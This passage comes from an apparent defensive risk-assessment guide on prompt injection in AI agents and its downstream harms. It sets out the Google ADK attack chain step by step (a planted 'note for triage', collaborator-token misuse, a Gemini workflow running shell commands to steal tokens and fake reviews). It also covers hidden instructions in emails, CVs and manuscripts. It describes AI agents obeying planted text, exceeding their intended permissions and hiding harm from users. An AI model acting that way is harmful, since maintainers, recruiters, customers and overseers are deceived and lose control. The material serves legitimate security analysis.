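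*Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) is more encouraging. It tested 15 models with 50 new prompts that falsely claimed authority, although the prompts didn't come from other agents. Twelve models never made the forbidden tool call in 500 trials each, while GPT-4.1-mini made it in 24% of its trials. The researchers had both changed the attack prompts and put the models under a restrictive policy, so it's unclear which change helped. Still, the results show that a rate measured with a few fixed prompts may not reflect how a model behaves in general. Claude Opus 4.6 also resisted attacks fairly well in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, where it followed planted instructions in 9.5% of tasks. In another 13.5%, it resisted them but failed to finish its assigned task.

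By contrast, in the delegation tests by He and colleagues, a second GPT-5.5 agent did what the first had refused to do. The most likely explanation for these mixed results is that recent models have become much better at doubting text that merely claims authority, but are still easy to influence when the surrounding software delivers the text as a genuine request.

### A comment that started a workflow

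Google's Agent Development Kit (ADK) is a toolkit for building AI agents. Saboo and Dong (2026) point out in *Build zero-trust AI agents with Google's Agent Development Kit* that such agents may issue refunds, modify databases and run code. Google develops the Python version of ADK in a public GitHub repository, where its maintainers also used AI agents to handle contributions. In *I'll Just Call You*, Lisichkin (2026) describes how a stranger could use one of the maintainers' agents to start another. He works for Pillar Security, which sells security products for AI agents.

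One agent sorted pull requests, which anyone with a GitHub account could submit. Its three tools let it view a pull request, add a label and post a comment. In *I'll just call you*, a poster for the DEF CON security conference, Lisichkin recalls that the impact at first looked "almost boring" because an attacker could only make the agent post a comment.

The repository also had workflows (automated jobs) that ran Google's Gemini model for maintainers. To start one, a maintainer posted a comment beginning with "@gemini-cli", and the rest of the comment became the model's prompt. The software ignored such comments from strangers. However, the triage agent posted through adk-bot, an ordinary user account that the owners had made a collaborator, so the software treated its comments as a collaborator's.

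```
stranger's pull request
  → triage agent, which can view, label and comment
  → comment from adk-bot, a collaborator's account
  → dispatch workflow, which accepts "@gemini-cli" from trusted accounts
  → Gemini agent, which can run shell commands
  → token that can edit comments and approve changes
  → maintainer, who decides whether to merge
```

Lisichkin built a copy of this arrangement to test it. At first the triage agent ignored his instructions, because its developers had told it to follow the project's contribution guidelines. He then wrote a pull request that met the guidelines and added a "note for triage". In the note, he wrote that changes to this part of the code went through an automated reviewer, and that triage started the review by posting a comment with a particular first line. The agent posted the comment, which started the Gemini workflow.

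The maintainers meant the Gemini agent to work only through a limited set of GitHub operations. But their settings didn't restrict its built-in tools, so it could run shell commands, and an attacker could use those to steal the workflow's access token. The attacker couldn't change the code with the token, but could edit other people's comments, submit reviews and dismiss requests for review, which was enough to fake a review.

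In Lisichkin's scenario, an attacker opens a pull request that mixes malicious code into a useful fix and waits for a collaborator to ask for a review. The attacker then opens a second pull request containing the injection. The Gemini agent rewrites the collaborator's comment on the first request to say that the changes look good and need only an automated check. It then posts a notice that the check has begun, approves the changes and removes the request for a human review. A maintainer who opens the page sees what looks like a normal, completed review, although no review took place.

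The evidence for the steps differs, and Lisichkin never ran the whole chain on Google's repository:

| Step | On the live repository | In Lisichkin's copy |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's text controls the triage agent's comment | Shown, by another researcher who made it print a marker | Shown |
| The comment comes from a collaborator | Visible on the agent's comments | Shown with one of his own accounts |
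| The comment starts the Gemini workflow | Not shown | Shown |
| The workflow's bot can approve changes | Shown, after a real collaborator asked for a review | Shown |
| The attacker fakes a complete review | Not shown | Shown |
| A maintainer merges malicious code | Not shown | Not shown |

Pillar calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a real production system. The system did have the connections that made the attack possible, but the table shows that nobody is known to have carried it out in full. The attack on Cline got further, though it went through a shared cache and needed no second agent.

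A list of the triage agent's tools would have given a reviewer almost no warning. Checking which account the tools used would have revealed a collaborator's token, which is a good reason to include accounts in any rating by permissions. But the reviewer would still have had to read a different workflow's trigger conditions to learn what a comment from that account could start. When a component's output is an event, the analyst therefore has to look up every rule that reacts to the component's account or wording.

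### New automation and a second path

Over the weekend after Lisichkin found this path, the maintainers added two more workflows. One ran whenever an outsider opened or updated an issue or pull request, and posted an analysis on some of them. The other ran when a trusted person commented "/adk-issue-fix" on an issue, and had an agent write a fix and open a pull request with it.

The analysis workflow also posted as adk-bot. A stranger could therefore write an issue that made the workflow post "/adk-issue-fix", and the bot's collaborator status would satisfy the rule about trusted people. The fixing agent would then read the issue and all its comments, including the stranger's.

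The agent's developers had tried to confine it to two programs, git and GitHub's command-line tool. A filter checked the first word of each command and rejected certain symbols. But git can launch other programs, and nothing checked the files the agent wrote, so the agent could save a script and have git run it. Lisichkin points out that an attacker might not need to escape the two permitted programs, since both already had adk-bot's access token.

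The fixing agent could reach three secrets: adk-bot's token, a Google API key and a key for a Google Cloud account. Lisichkin recorded a video of the whole chain, from an issue to the theft of adk-bot's token, but he doesn't say in his article where he ran it. He couldn't tell from public information whether the token would let an attacker change the main code. The workflow's configuration requested permission to write to the code, but that permission applied to a different token that the workflow didn't use.

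Lisichkin reported this second path to Google on 5 June 2026, three days after the first. The affected workflows were gone from the repository by 2 July. The repository had acquired a worse path within days because a comment from adk-bot could start more things. Nobody had to change the triage agent or give it new permissions for this to happen.

### Two verdicts on severity

Google's reward panel decided on 9 July that the first report did "not meet the bar for a financial reward". It accepted that Lisichkin had shown how to steal a token that could be used to tamper with a pull request. But GitHub didn't merge changes automatically after the bot's review, so a maintainer still had to merge the malicious one. The panel doesn't reward reports in which compromising the software depends on tricking a person. Google hardened the repository anyway and gave Lisichkin an honourable mention.

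Lisichkin argues that every part of the system was defensible on its own, and that threat models built around individual components "miss this entirely". Pillar profits if companies believe that, but the two paths support his argument fairly well. He also concedes that measures such as human review kept the flaws from compromising the ADK repository, so he and Google disagree mostly about how much credit to give the last safeguard, rather than about the facts.

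That safeguard covers only some of the harm. Google gave a similar reason for assessing the second path as less serious: code passes through a further internal import and review before it reaches the codebase. This would help against malicious code but not against the theft of a cloud key, which an attacker would have as soon as the fixing agent ran their command. Google confirmed that the key gave access to services including Vertex AI, its platform for building and running AI models, in a project used only for managing GitHub. When Lisichkin published his article on 3 August, the panel hadn't yet ruled on the second report. A map should show the stolen key and the malicious release as separate endpoints, because only the release has to get past a maintainer.

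Google's argument holds for the malicious release if the maintainer reads the code before merging it. But the attack was designed for a maintainer who relies on the comments and approvals beside the code, and the attacker has already written those.

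## When people decide on the output

A maintainer who merges malicious code uses their own right to merge, which the attacker never had. The map should therefore include people as consumers with their own authority. The supervisor in the ticket system can grant exceptions, close complaints and approve refunds that the agent can't.

Unlike most programs, a person can become suspicious and look something up. Whether they do, and how much checking helps, depends largely on whether they see the source, have time to check it and can reverse the decision later. These conditions vary with how the person uses the output.

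| Use | Example in the ticket system | Sees the source? | Has time to check? | Can reverse the decision? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary read in place of the original | The supervisor closes a complaint after reading three sentences | Only by opening the ticket | Rarely, since the summary exists to save that time | Yes, if the customer complains again |
| Score that ranks people or work | Staff answer the 20 tickets that a model scores as most urgent | For those 20, but not for the rest | For those 20 | Not for a ticket that nobody opens |
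| Warning that is or isn't raised | The summary mentions possible fraud, or leaves it out | Probably after a warning, rarely without one | Usually, but a missing warning gives no reason to check | Only until the money leaves |
| Proposed action to approve | The refund agent asks the supervisor to approve $900 | Only if the screen also shows the order | Seconds, if there are dozens of requests | Not easily once the customer has the money |

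### Summaries and warnings

Google's Gemini can summarise an email in Gmail at the click of a button. Figueroa (2025), in *Phishing For Gemini*, describes how a researcher made such a summary carry a false security warning. The full attack would go like this:

1. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking email that also contains an instruction in invisible text, tagged as if an administrator had written it.
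2. The recipient opens the email and asks Gemini to summarise it.
3. Gemini follows the instruction and ends its summary with a warning that the recipient's password is no longer safe, plus a phone number to call.
4. The recipient calls, and the attacker talks them into revealing the password.

The researcher demonstrated the first three steps, but nobody measured how many people would call. Android Central's *Turns out Gmail's AI email summaries aren't as secure as we thought* reports that Google had not seen the trick in real attacks. Figueroa rates the social impact as moderate, because an attacker can send the email in bulk but each recipient still has to act.

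A careful recipient who checks the open email would find only harmless text, because the model also processed text that the person can't see. Checking might even make the warning more convincing, since nothing in the visible email explains it and it therefore seems to come from Google.

A summary can also mislead by leaving something out. Suppose a thief takes over a customer's account and asks for a refund to a new bank account. The summariser would normally mention the new bank account, and the supervisor would phone the customer. If hidden text in the ticket makes the summariser leave that detail out, the refund looks routine to the supervisor. Readers may become suspicious of a false warning if acting on it would mean doing something unusual, but a missing warning gives them no reason to open the ticket.

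### A hidden line in a CV

David C gives the example of a CV with hidden text. Suppose 200 people apply, the model scores every CV, and a recruiter reads the top ten. A hidden line lifts one candidate from 60th to fourth. The recruiter opens that CV and sees an ordinary document.

Suppose an AI component ranks job applicants and a recruiter reads only the top ten CVs. If the component wrongly places a plainly unsuitable candidate in the top ten, the recruiter turns them down and loses a few minutes. But the person who would have come tenth is now eleventh, and nobody reads their CV. The recruiter can't correct that mistake because they don't know about it. Reviewing only the top of a ranking therefore protects the employer from a bad hire better than it protects the other candidates from being overlooked.

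Baxi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models*, measured how much one added sentence changes a candidate's rank. They asked two models to rank pools of ten invented CVs for an IT support job. They tested one sentence that only praised the candidate as exceptionally well qualified and another that told the model to classify the candidate as superior to everyone else.

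| Candidate and added sentence | Average gain with DeepSeek-V3.2 | Average gain with GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| One of ten equal candidates, praise | 4.2 places | 0.6 places |
| One of ten equal candidates, instruction | 4.1 places | 2.4 places |
| Weaker candidate in a mixed pool, praise | 3.0 places | None |
| Weaker candidate in a mixed pool, instruction | 6.5 places | 2.6 places |

Ten equal candidates have an average rank of 5.5, so a gain of four places moves a candidate from the average almost to the top. The mixed pools contained five candidates with ten years' experience and five with five years'. A model that ranked strictly by experience would place the less experienced candidates eighth on average, so a gain of 6.5 places would move one of them from that average past nearly all the more experienced candidates.

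The advantage shrank as more candidates used the trick. With DeepSeek-V3.2 and equal candidates, it had almost vanished once about 80% used it. Far fewer real applicants do. In *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found hidden manipulation in about 1% of 196,682 real CVs from the recruitment company hireEZ.

More than 90% of those manipulated CVs contained hidden claims, such as extra skills or requirements copied from the job advert, and no instruction to the model. In a test, two general detectors for prompt injection caught only 5% and 7% of the manipulated CVs. Some hidden keywords dated from 2019, when candidates were presumably targeting older screening software. The study did not measure whether the hidden text got anyone an interview, and Baxi's experiments did not include a human recruiter.

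*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested what people do with a skewed recommendation. Its 528 participants worked through 1,526 screening scenarios, picking three of five candidates each time. They had four minutes to read the job description and all five CVs. Without AI advice, they chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they chose that group up to 90% of the time.

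The candidates in that experiment were about equally qualified, so no one had to pick an obviously worse CV to follow the AI. A recruiter would probably resist a recommendation for someone plainly unsuitable. The danger is greatest when candidates are of similar quality, which is also when Baxi and colleagues found that a hidden sentence reliably worked.

People seem to make less biased choices when they think more about them. Participants who first took a test of their unconscious associations were 13% more likely to select candidates who didn't fit common stereotypes. Kaya (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, found that recruiters on a real platform produced lists with less gender bias than an AI did alone, and that more deliberation made the results fairer.

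### Hidden instructions in manuscripts

Some researchers who review papers for journals and conferences have a language model do part of the work. In July 2025, the newspaper *Nikkei Asia* reported that authors were hiding instructions to those models in their manuscripts. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) then identified 18 such papers on the preprint site arXiv. Ten contained instructions to give a positive review, three to recommend acceptance, and two to do both.

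The other three specified most of the review's content. They listed strengths to praise, such as novelty, and minor, easily fixed weaknesses to mention. A reviewer skimming the result would see both praise and criticism and might well think the review was balanced. Lin considers 18 a lower bound, because authors could hide a prompt during review and remove it before publishing.

Some people defended the hidden prompts as a trap for reviewers who break rules against using AI. Lin replies that a real trap would use a neutral instruction, such as one to review a different paper, while these prompts consistently favoured the author. In his own tests, hidden prompts made no difference when he explicitly asked the model for critical comments, so their effect depends partly on what the reviewer asks for.

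Estimates of how much hidden prompts affect scores vary widely. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) reports that most of the models tested accepted 100% of papers with a favourable hidden prompt and none with an unfavourable one. In *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (2025), a hidden instruction in 1,441 papers raised the average score by only about 0.35 points, to 7.21. The two studies used different models and prompts, and a small change in the average can hide large changes near the acceptance threshold.

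In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) compared 12 models on 898 papers. They altered a font so that an instruction to give only a positive review looked like a copyright notice to a human reader. Among the papers that each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, they counted how many reached 8 or more with the instruction present.

| Model | Papers lifted to 8 or more |
|---|---|
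| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.8% |

The choice of model clearly matters a lot, but the low figure for GPT-5.4 comes from one fixed instruction. With Gemini 3 Flash, changing the instruction's wording altered the results more than moving or repeating it. The written reviews may also change when the score doesn't. Claude Haiku 4.5 seldom raised its score much, yet 39% of its reviews of low-scoring papers contained fewer negative comments than before. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation between two reviews of the same paper. *When Reject Turns into Accept* (2025) similarly found that commercial models mostly did not turn a rejection into an acceptance, although their scores still drifted.

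These experiments end when the model writes its review. The organisers of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) inadvertently tested the next step, in which a person passes the text on. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how ICML tried to catch reviewers who used a language model after promising not to. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the PDF telling any model to include both in its review.

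The phrases appeared in 795 reviews by 506 people, about 1% of all reviews. A person checked every case, and the organisers estimated the chance of any false accusation at 0.0001. These reviewers had submitted, under their own names, words that somebody else had planted. The review process decides which research a major conference accepts.

That shows that text can pass from a hidden instruction through a person into a real decision process, but not how likely a person is to pass it on. Nobody knows how many reviewers used a model but noticed the phrases or rewrote the text. A harmless phrase is also easier to miss than a wrong verdict, and people who break a promise to avoid AI may be unusually careless. However, most of the frontier models the organisers tested followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. A model that refuses an obvious demand for praise may still follow a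 request that looks harmless.

### How often people follow wrong advice

Medical studies measure reliance on wrong advice more directly, because researchers can plant the errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 doctors in Pakistan each diagnosed six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

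Doctors who received only correct recommendations scored 84.9% on average, compared with 73.3% for those who received some with planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. That gap is an average over all six cases, so if the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, they lowered scores on those three by about 28 points.

Having the source in view doesn't necessarily prevent this. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were always right, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On those, even though the radiologists could see the images themselves, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the inexperienced and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the very experienced. An attacker might similarly benefit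 from users' trust in a summariser that is nearly always right.

AI advice also makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which access to AI advice nearly eliminated "I don't know" answers and made participants more confident, although the advice was usually wrong. When accuracy was rewarded, participants relied on the AI less and answered more accurately, but they still said "I don't know" far less often than people without AI. "I don't know" would often be the right response for the supervisor reading a summary, because the supervisor would then open the ticket.

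In *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026), nine general cardiologists assessed 107 patients. One cardiologist assessed each case with help from AMIE, an experimental Google system, and another assessed it without. Specialists who didn't know which cardiologists had used AMIE found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones.

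The cardiologists reported that AMIE made up something probably significant in 6.5% of cases. Once, it described a heart muscle abnormality that the imaging reports didn't mention, then withdrew the claim when the cardiologist questioned it. Another time, it flagged two measurements as contradictory. The cardiologist checked the patient's records and found that both were right, because the patient had received treatment between them.

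The cardiologists had the scans and other raw data, while AMIE had only text reports, so they could check its claims against evidence that it hadn't written and couldn't change. The trial counted only the fabrications that a cardiologist noticed, though the specialists' ratings suggest that the benefit of AMIE's help outweighed the harm from any others. The trial also had no attacker. AMIE backed down when challenged, but a compromised component could defend a false claim and invent reasons for it.

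More explanation from the model does not replace separate evidence. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer more to AI output when it is harder to verify, and that explanations sometimes increase their trust in wrong recommendations.

### Approving an agent's requests

Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably safe, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the agent's plans, but someone can reject a plan because they dislike it, without having spotted any danger.

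Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

An automatic check, in which a model classifies each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was making that check the default, so it had an interest in the comparison. The testers also worked in an environment where mistakes had no consequences for them, and people may take more care with their own systems. Even so, 13.6% is a poor result for what many designs treat as the final safeguard.

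By the detailed counts, the testers would also have added little to the automatic check. It let 116 dangerous commands through, and the testers stopped six of those, or about 5%. If the two had failed independently, the testers would have stopped about 16. The testers and the check seem to have missed many of the same commands, so an analyst who assumed the safeguards were independent would underestimate the risk. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, which makes sense if they do it rarely and carefully.

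A supervisor approving refunds is in a similar position to those testers. The request might read "Refund $900, goodwill exception already agreed" and show the ticket summary as evidence. If an attacker controls the summary, both the request and its evidence come from the attacker, so the supervisor can study that screen for ten minutes without finding anything that would expose the lie.

### When a wrong answer matters less

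Meta's view that misinformation is a less serious effect of prompt injection holds for some decisions. If an employee asks an assistant which form to use and gets the wrong answer, someone will probably return the form. A supervisor who uses the summary only to decide which ticket to open next loses a minute if it is wrong. In both cases the person soon discovers the error, loses little, and can correct it.

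Rating a component as low risk because a person decides on its output is a mistake when the decision is serious, because a false sentence can then cause as much harm as the person's authority allows. A wrong diagnosis may delay treatment, and a revealed password may give a thief years of private email. The rating also fails when the person who decides never sees the harm, as when a recruiter never reads about a candidate because the component left them out. That loss may be large for the candidate even if it looks small to the company. Small errors can also add up. A summary that wrongly costs the company $20 hardly matters once, but a trick that works on every ticket may cost more in total than one fraudulent refund of $900.

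For each person on the map, the analyst should record the worst decision that a false output could plausibly support. The same three sentences might be low risk if a trainee who can only forward tickets reads them, but high risk if the supervisor does.

### Whether human approval ends a path

Human review can work well, as the cardiologists show, but the ICML reviewers and Anthropic's testers show that it can also become a formality. Requiring somebody to approve the result therefore doesn't guarantee that a path is safe. Google relied partly on the opposite argument when it pointed out that a maintainer still had to merge the malicious code.

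Approval ends a path when it is an independent check made before the harm happens. A supervisor who looks up the order will refuse to pay $900 for a $30 lamp, but people sometimes skip the lookup, unlike ordinary code. If the supervisor can't look up the order, or has 50 more requests waiting, the analyst should continue the path through the supervisor to the payment.

Some decisions, such as whether a customer deserves sympathy or a paper is original, can't be checked against a record. A person can still judge these better than a model can, but only by reading the source and forming a view of it. A policy that tells staff to "review the AI's recommendation" doesn't ensure that they do this, so the analyst has to find out what they open and how long they spend on it.

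## Calculating a rating from the map

With the supervisor, the refund agent and the other consumers on the map, the company knows how a false summary could cost it money. It doesn't yet know whether to fix the summariser before the dozens of other components it runs. For that it needs a figure it can compare across components, and the simplest is the expected loss per year:

**yearly loss = N × p × the sum over all consumers of (q × L)**

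- **N** is the number of hostile inputs the component receives in a year.
- **p** is the chance that one of them compromises the component.
- **q** is the pass-on probability, here the chance that a compromised output goes on to cause the loss through that consumer.
- **L** is the size of the loss.

N × p is the average number of compromises in a year, and the sum is the average cost of one compromise.

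N and L have to use the same unit. A customer who finds a trick that works will probably send it again, from other accounts or through friends. The company can either count every copy in N and enter the cost of one refund as L, or count the trick once in N and enter the cost of all the copies as L, as the example below does. Mixing the two methods would count the copies twice.

### The ticket summariser in dollars

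All the figures in this example are invented. The company receives 200 hostile tickets a year (N = 200), and each has a 2% chance of compromising the summariser (p = 0.02). If the company gets 20,000 tickets a year in total, 1% are hostile, about the same as the share of manipulated CVs that researchers found at hireEZ. Dishonest customers may be more or less common than dishonest applicants.

| Consumer | Loss | q | L | q × L |
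|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search index | A colleague finds the false summary later and grants similar exceptions | 0.10 | $5,000 | $500 |
| Assistant's memory | The assistant repeats a false refund policy until someone deletes the note | 0.05 | $20,000 | $1,000 |
| Refund agent | The agent pays about 40 refunds of just under $1,000 before anyone notices | 0.25 | $40,000 | $10,000 |
| Supervisor | The supervisor wrongly grants a large exception | 0.10 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
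| **Total per compromise** | | | | **$12,500** |

The company can expect 200 × 0.02 = 4 compromises a year, which cost 4 × $12,500 = $50,000. A rating based on the summariser's own permissions would be about zero.

Suppose the payment system checks each refund against the order, and this cuts the refund agent's q from 0.25 to 0.01. The refund agent's line in the table falls to $400, the total per compromise to $2,900 and the yearly loss to $11,600. Most of the remaining loss comes from the memory and the supervisor, which this check doesn't cover.

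### Longer paths and shared losses

A single q can combine the chances of several steps. The false summary in the search index causes harm only if a colleague finds it, relies on it and gets the exception past the accounts department. If the chances of these steps are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8, then q = 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.10.

Each of these probabilities is conditional on the steps before it. The 0.25 is the chance that a colleague relies on the summary given that they have found it. Someone who searches for old cases is probably looking for a precedent, so the figure for staff in general would be too low. The same applies to safeguards used in sequence. Anthropic's paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands overall, but only about 5% of those that the automatic check had missed. The chance that a command gets past both is therefore the check's failure rate multiplied by about 0.95, not 0.864.

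Expected losses from different consumers can be added even when the events are related. If a false summary that fools the refund agent usually fools the supervisor too, the average yearly loss is still the sum of the two expected losses, provided that the company would lose both amounts. The yearly loss varies more, however, because the two losses tend to happen together.

Adding goes wrong when two paths lead to the same loss. On the map, the refund agent reads the summary directly but can also find it by searching the index. Suppose the direct route has a q of 0.25 and the route through the index 0.10, and either one leads to the same $40,000 in refunds. Adding them gives 0.35, which counts the money twice whenever both routes work. The analyst needs the chance that at least one works:

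- If one route works only when the other does, the chance is 0.25.
- If the routes are independent, it is 1 − (0.75 × 0.90) = 0.325.
- If they never both work, it is 0.35.

The expected loss per compromise is therefore between $10,000 and $14,000. An analyst who doesn't know how the routes are related can report that range. In the worked example, the refund agent's q of 0.25 already covers both routes, and the search index's line covers only what staff do.

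The same applies to stolen credentials. Once a thief has Cline's publishing key, stealing it again through another path does no further damage.

### Which input matters most

Halving each input in turn shows how much the total depends on it.

| Input halved | Yearly loss |
|---|---|
| None | $50,000 |
| N or p | $25,000 |
| Refund agent's q or L | $30,000 |
| Memory's q or L | $48,000 |
| Supervisor's q or L | $48,000 |
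| Search index's q or L | $49,000 |

N and p have the largest effect because they multiply everything else. They are also hard to estimate, since published values for p differ by a factor of 80 or more. So the $50,000 total could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

But N and p affect every path equally, so they don't affect which path the company should fix first. That depends on q and L, and the refund agent accounts for 80% of the loss. Its q would have to be below 0.025, a tenth of the assumed value, for the memory or the supervisor to matter as much. A company can therefore be fairly confident about where to put a check even if its estimate of the total is very uncertain.

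The formula can also give the highest p at which the summariser counts as harmless. If the company is willing to ignore a yearly loss of $1,000, that limit is 1,000 ÷ (200 × 12,500), or 0.04%.

### What 2026 measurements say about p

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a large public contest in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. An attack counted as a success only if the agent did the harmful thing and its reply to the user gave no sign of it. The attackers saw the conversation up to the point where their text entered, and they knew exactly which action they had to cause. Real attackers seldom know this much, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their results as an upper bound on how vulnerable an agent is in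 a single turn, not as an estimate of how often real attacks succeed.

In *INFUSE*, Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 19 models, from GPT-3.5-Turbo to GPT-5.4, on 40 long computing tasks with 56 attack scenarios. They planted instructions in places such as file names, configuration files and terminal output, and ran each combination of model, task and attack once. The average attack success rate was 19.6% when a judge model scored the runs and 15.4% when fixed checks looked for signs of harm. Under the judge model's scoring, rates for individual models ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%. The average is higher than in the contest, even though nobody adapted the attacks to each target. One likely reason is that several of the 19 models are small or old, and a company might choose a model like that to summarise tickets.

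Companies that sell models publish their own figures. VentureBeat reports that, according to the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. Within 200 attempts, the success rate was 78.6% without the safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. The same model can therefore have a p of zero or 17.8%, depending on where it works.

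Newer models do much better. The Decoder reports that no attack on Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, although so small a sample can't rule out a true success rate of 1 or 2%. In the Gray Swan test, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, 2.6% against Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2.8% against its Fable 5. Anthropic's *System Card* for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) calls Mythos 5.1 the company's most robust model yet on the external test for indirect injection.

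The same document reports that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorization, such as "A supervisor has approved a goodwill refund", somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Upgrading both of the company's components to this model might therefore improve p, by making the summariser harder to compromise, but worsen q, by making the refund agent easier to deceive.

The table below puts some of these rates into the example, with everything else unchanged.

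| Measurement | Attacker | Success rate | Yearly loss in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest, Claude Opus 4.5 | People who see the context, per attempt | 0.5% | $12,500 |
| Contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro | People who see the context, per attempt | 8.5% | $212,500 |
| INFUSE, most resistant model | Prepared attacks, one run each | 3.2% | $80,000 |
| INFUSE, least resistant model | Prepared attacks, one run each | 41.9% | $1,047,500 |
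| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | One attempt | 17.8% | $445,000 |
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan | Up to 15 attempts | 2.0% | $50,000 |

The million-dollar figure isn't a believable forecast, because it implies 84 compromises a year, and the company would surely notice and switch off the refund agent long before the year ended. It does show that a model from the bottom of such a list should not be put in front of an unchecked payment tool.

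The last row needs a different N from the others because its 2.0% is an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in 15 attempts. That figure fits if N counts attackers who each send up to 15 tickets, but if N counts tickets, p has to be the success rate of one ticket. The average rate per attempt is between 0.13% and 2.0%, because the chance of succeeding at least once can't be lower than the chance on any single attempt or higher than the 15 chances added together. With 200 separate tickets, the yearly loss is therefore between about $3,300 and $50,000.

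The usual assumption that attempts are independent can greatly overstate how quickly repeated attacks succeed. Attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would pass 78.6% after about eight, but reaching that figure took up to 200. Some targets evidently fail after a few attempts while others withstand many. In the contest, however, successes against each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, as N × p assumes. Those attempts came from hundreds of people and covered many scenarios, so they resemble a year of tickets from different customers more closely than 200 attacks on one target.

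Comparing models is risky even within one test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes Shade, an attacking model that Gray Swan trained on tactics from its public contests. Gray Swan took 85 recorded runs of coding and personal agents and replayed each from the point where an outsider's text could enter. Shade was trained against Claude models, so a low attack success rate for another model may partly reflect that training. Replaying a run on a different model can also cause odd behaviour.

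The company also cannot infer p from a model's general capability. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between capability and robustness, and so did Nguyen and colleagues (r = −0.28 between attack success and a standard knowledge test).

All these tests also don't quite fit a summariser. They mostly count harmful actions by agents with tools, but a summariser is compromised as soon as it writes the attacker's false sentence, which may be much easier to bring about. A customer could write "Your supervisor agreed to this on the phone", with no hidden instruction, and a poor summary might report the agreement as a fact. None of these tests measures how often that happens.

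For the ticket summariser, the attacker sees neither the prompt nor the summary, which suggests a lower p than in the contest, but the cheap model and easier goal suggest a higher one. Until the company has tested its own component, a range of 0.5% to 10% seems fair, which gives a yearly loss of $12,500 to $250,000.

### How existing severity scales count downstream harm

Many companies already score security flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Version 3 covered harm beyond the flawed product with a metric called Scope, which users found confusing and hard to measure, according to Tenable. Version 4.0 drops Scope. Instead, the assessor rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as none, low or high, once for the vulnerable system and once for "subsequent systems". The Eclipse Foundation explains that a subsequent system is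 any other system the attack might affect.

Scoring harm to subsequent systems comes close to rating a component by its consumers, but the money at stake hardly affects the score. A false summary is a low loss of integrity in the summariser, which an attacker can reach over the network without an account, special conditions or anyone's help. If the assessor enters no harm to subsequent systems, those settings give 6.9, at the top of the Medium band. If the assessor counts fraudulent refunds as a high loss of integrity in the payment system, the score rises to 7.7, which is High. If the assessor counts them as a low loss, perhaps because of the $1,000 limit, the score stays at 6.9, the same as if no refund agent used the summary.

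OWASP has built a scale for agents on top of CVSS, called the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, announced version 0.8 on 19 March. The method starts from the CVSS 4.0 score and closes part of the gap between it and 10:

**AIVSS = [CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (F ÷ 10) × T] × M**

F is the sum of ten factors, each worth 0, 0.5 or 1: autonomy, tools, control by natural language, use of context, unpredictability, opacity, lasting memory, changing identity, interaction with other agents, and self-modification. T depends on whether anyone has exploited the flaw and defaults to 0.97. M is 1.0 with weak mitigations, 0.83 with partial ones and 0.67 with strong ones.

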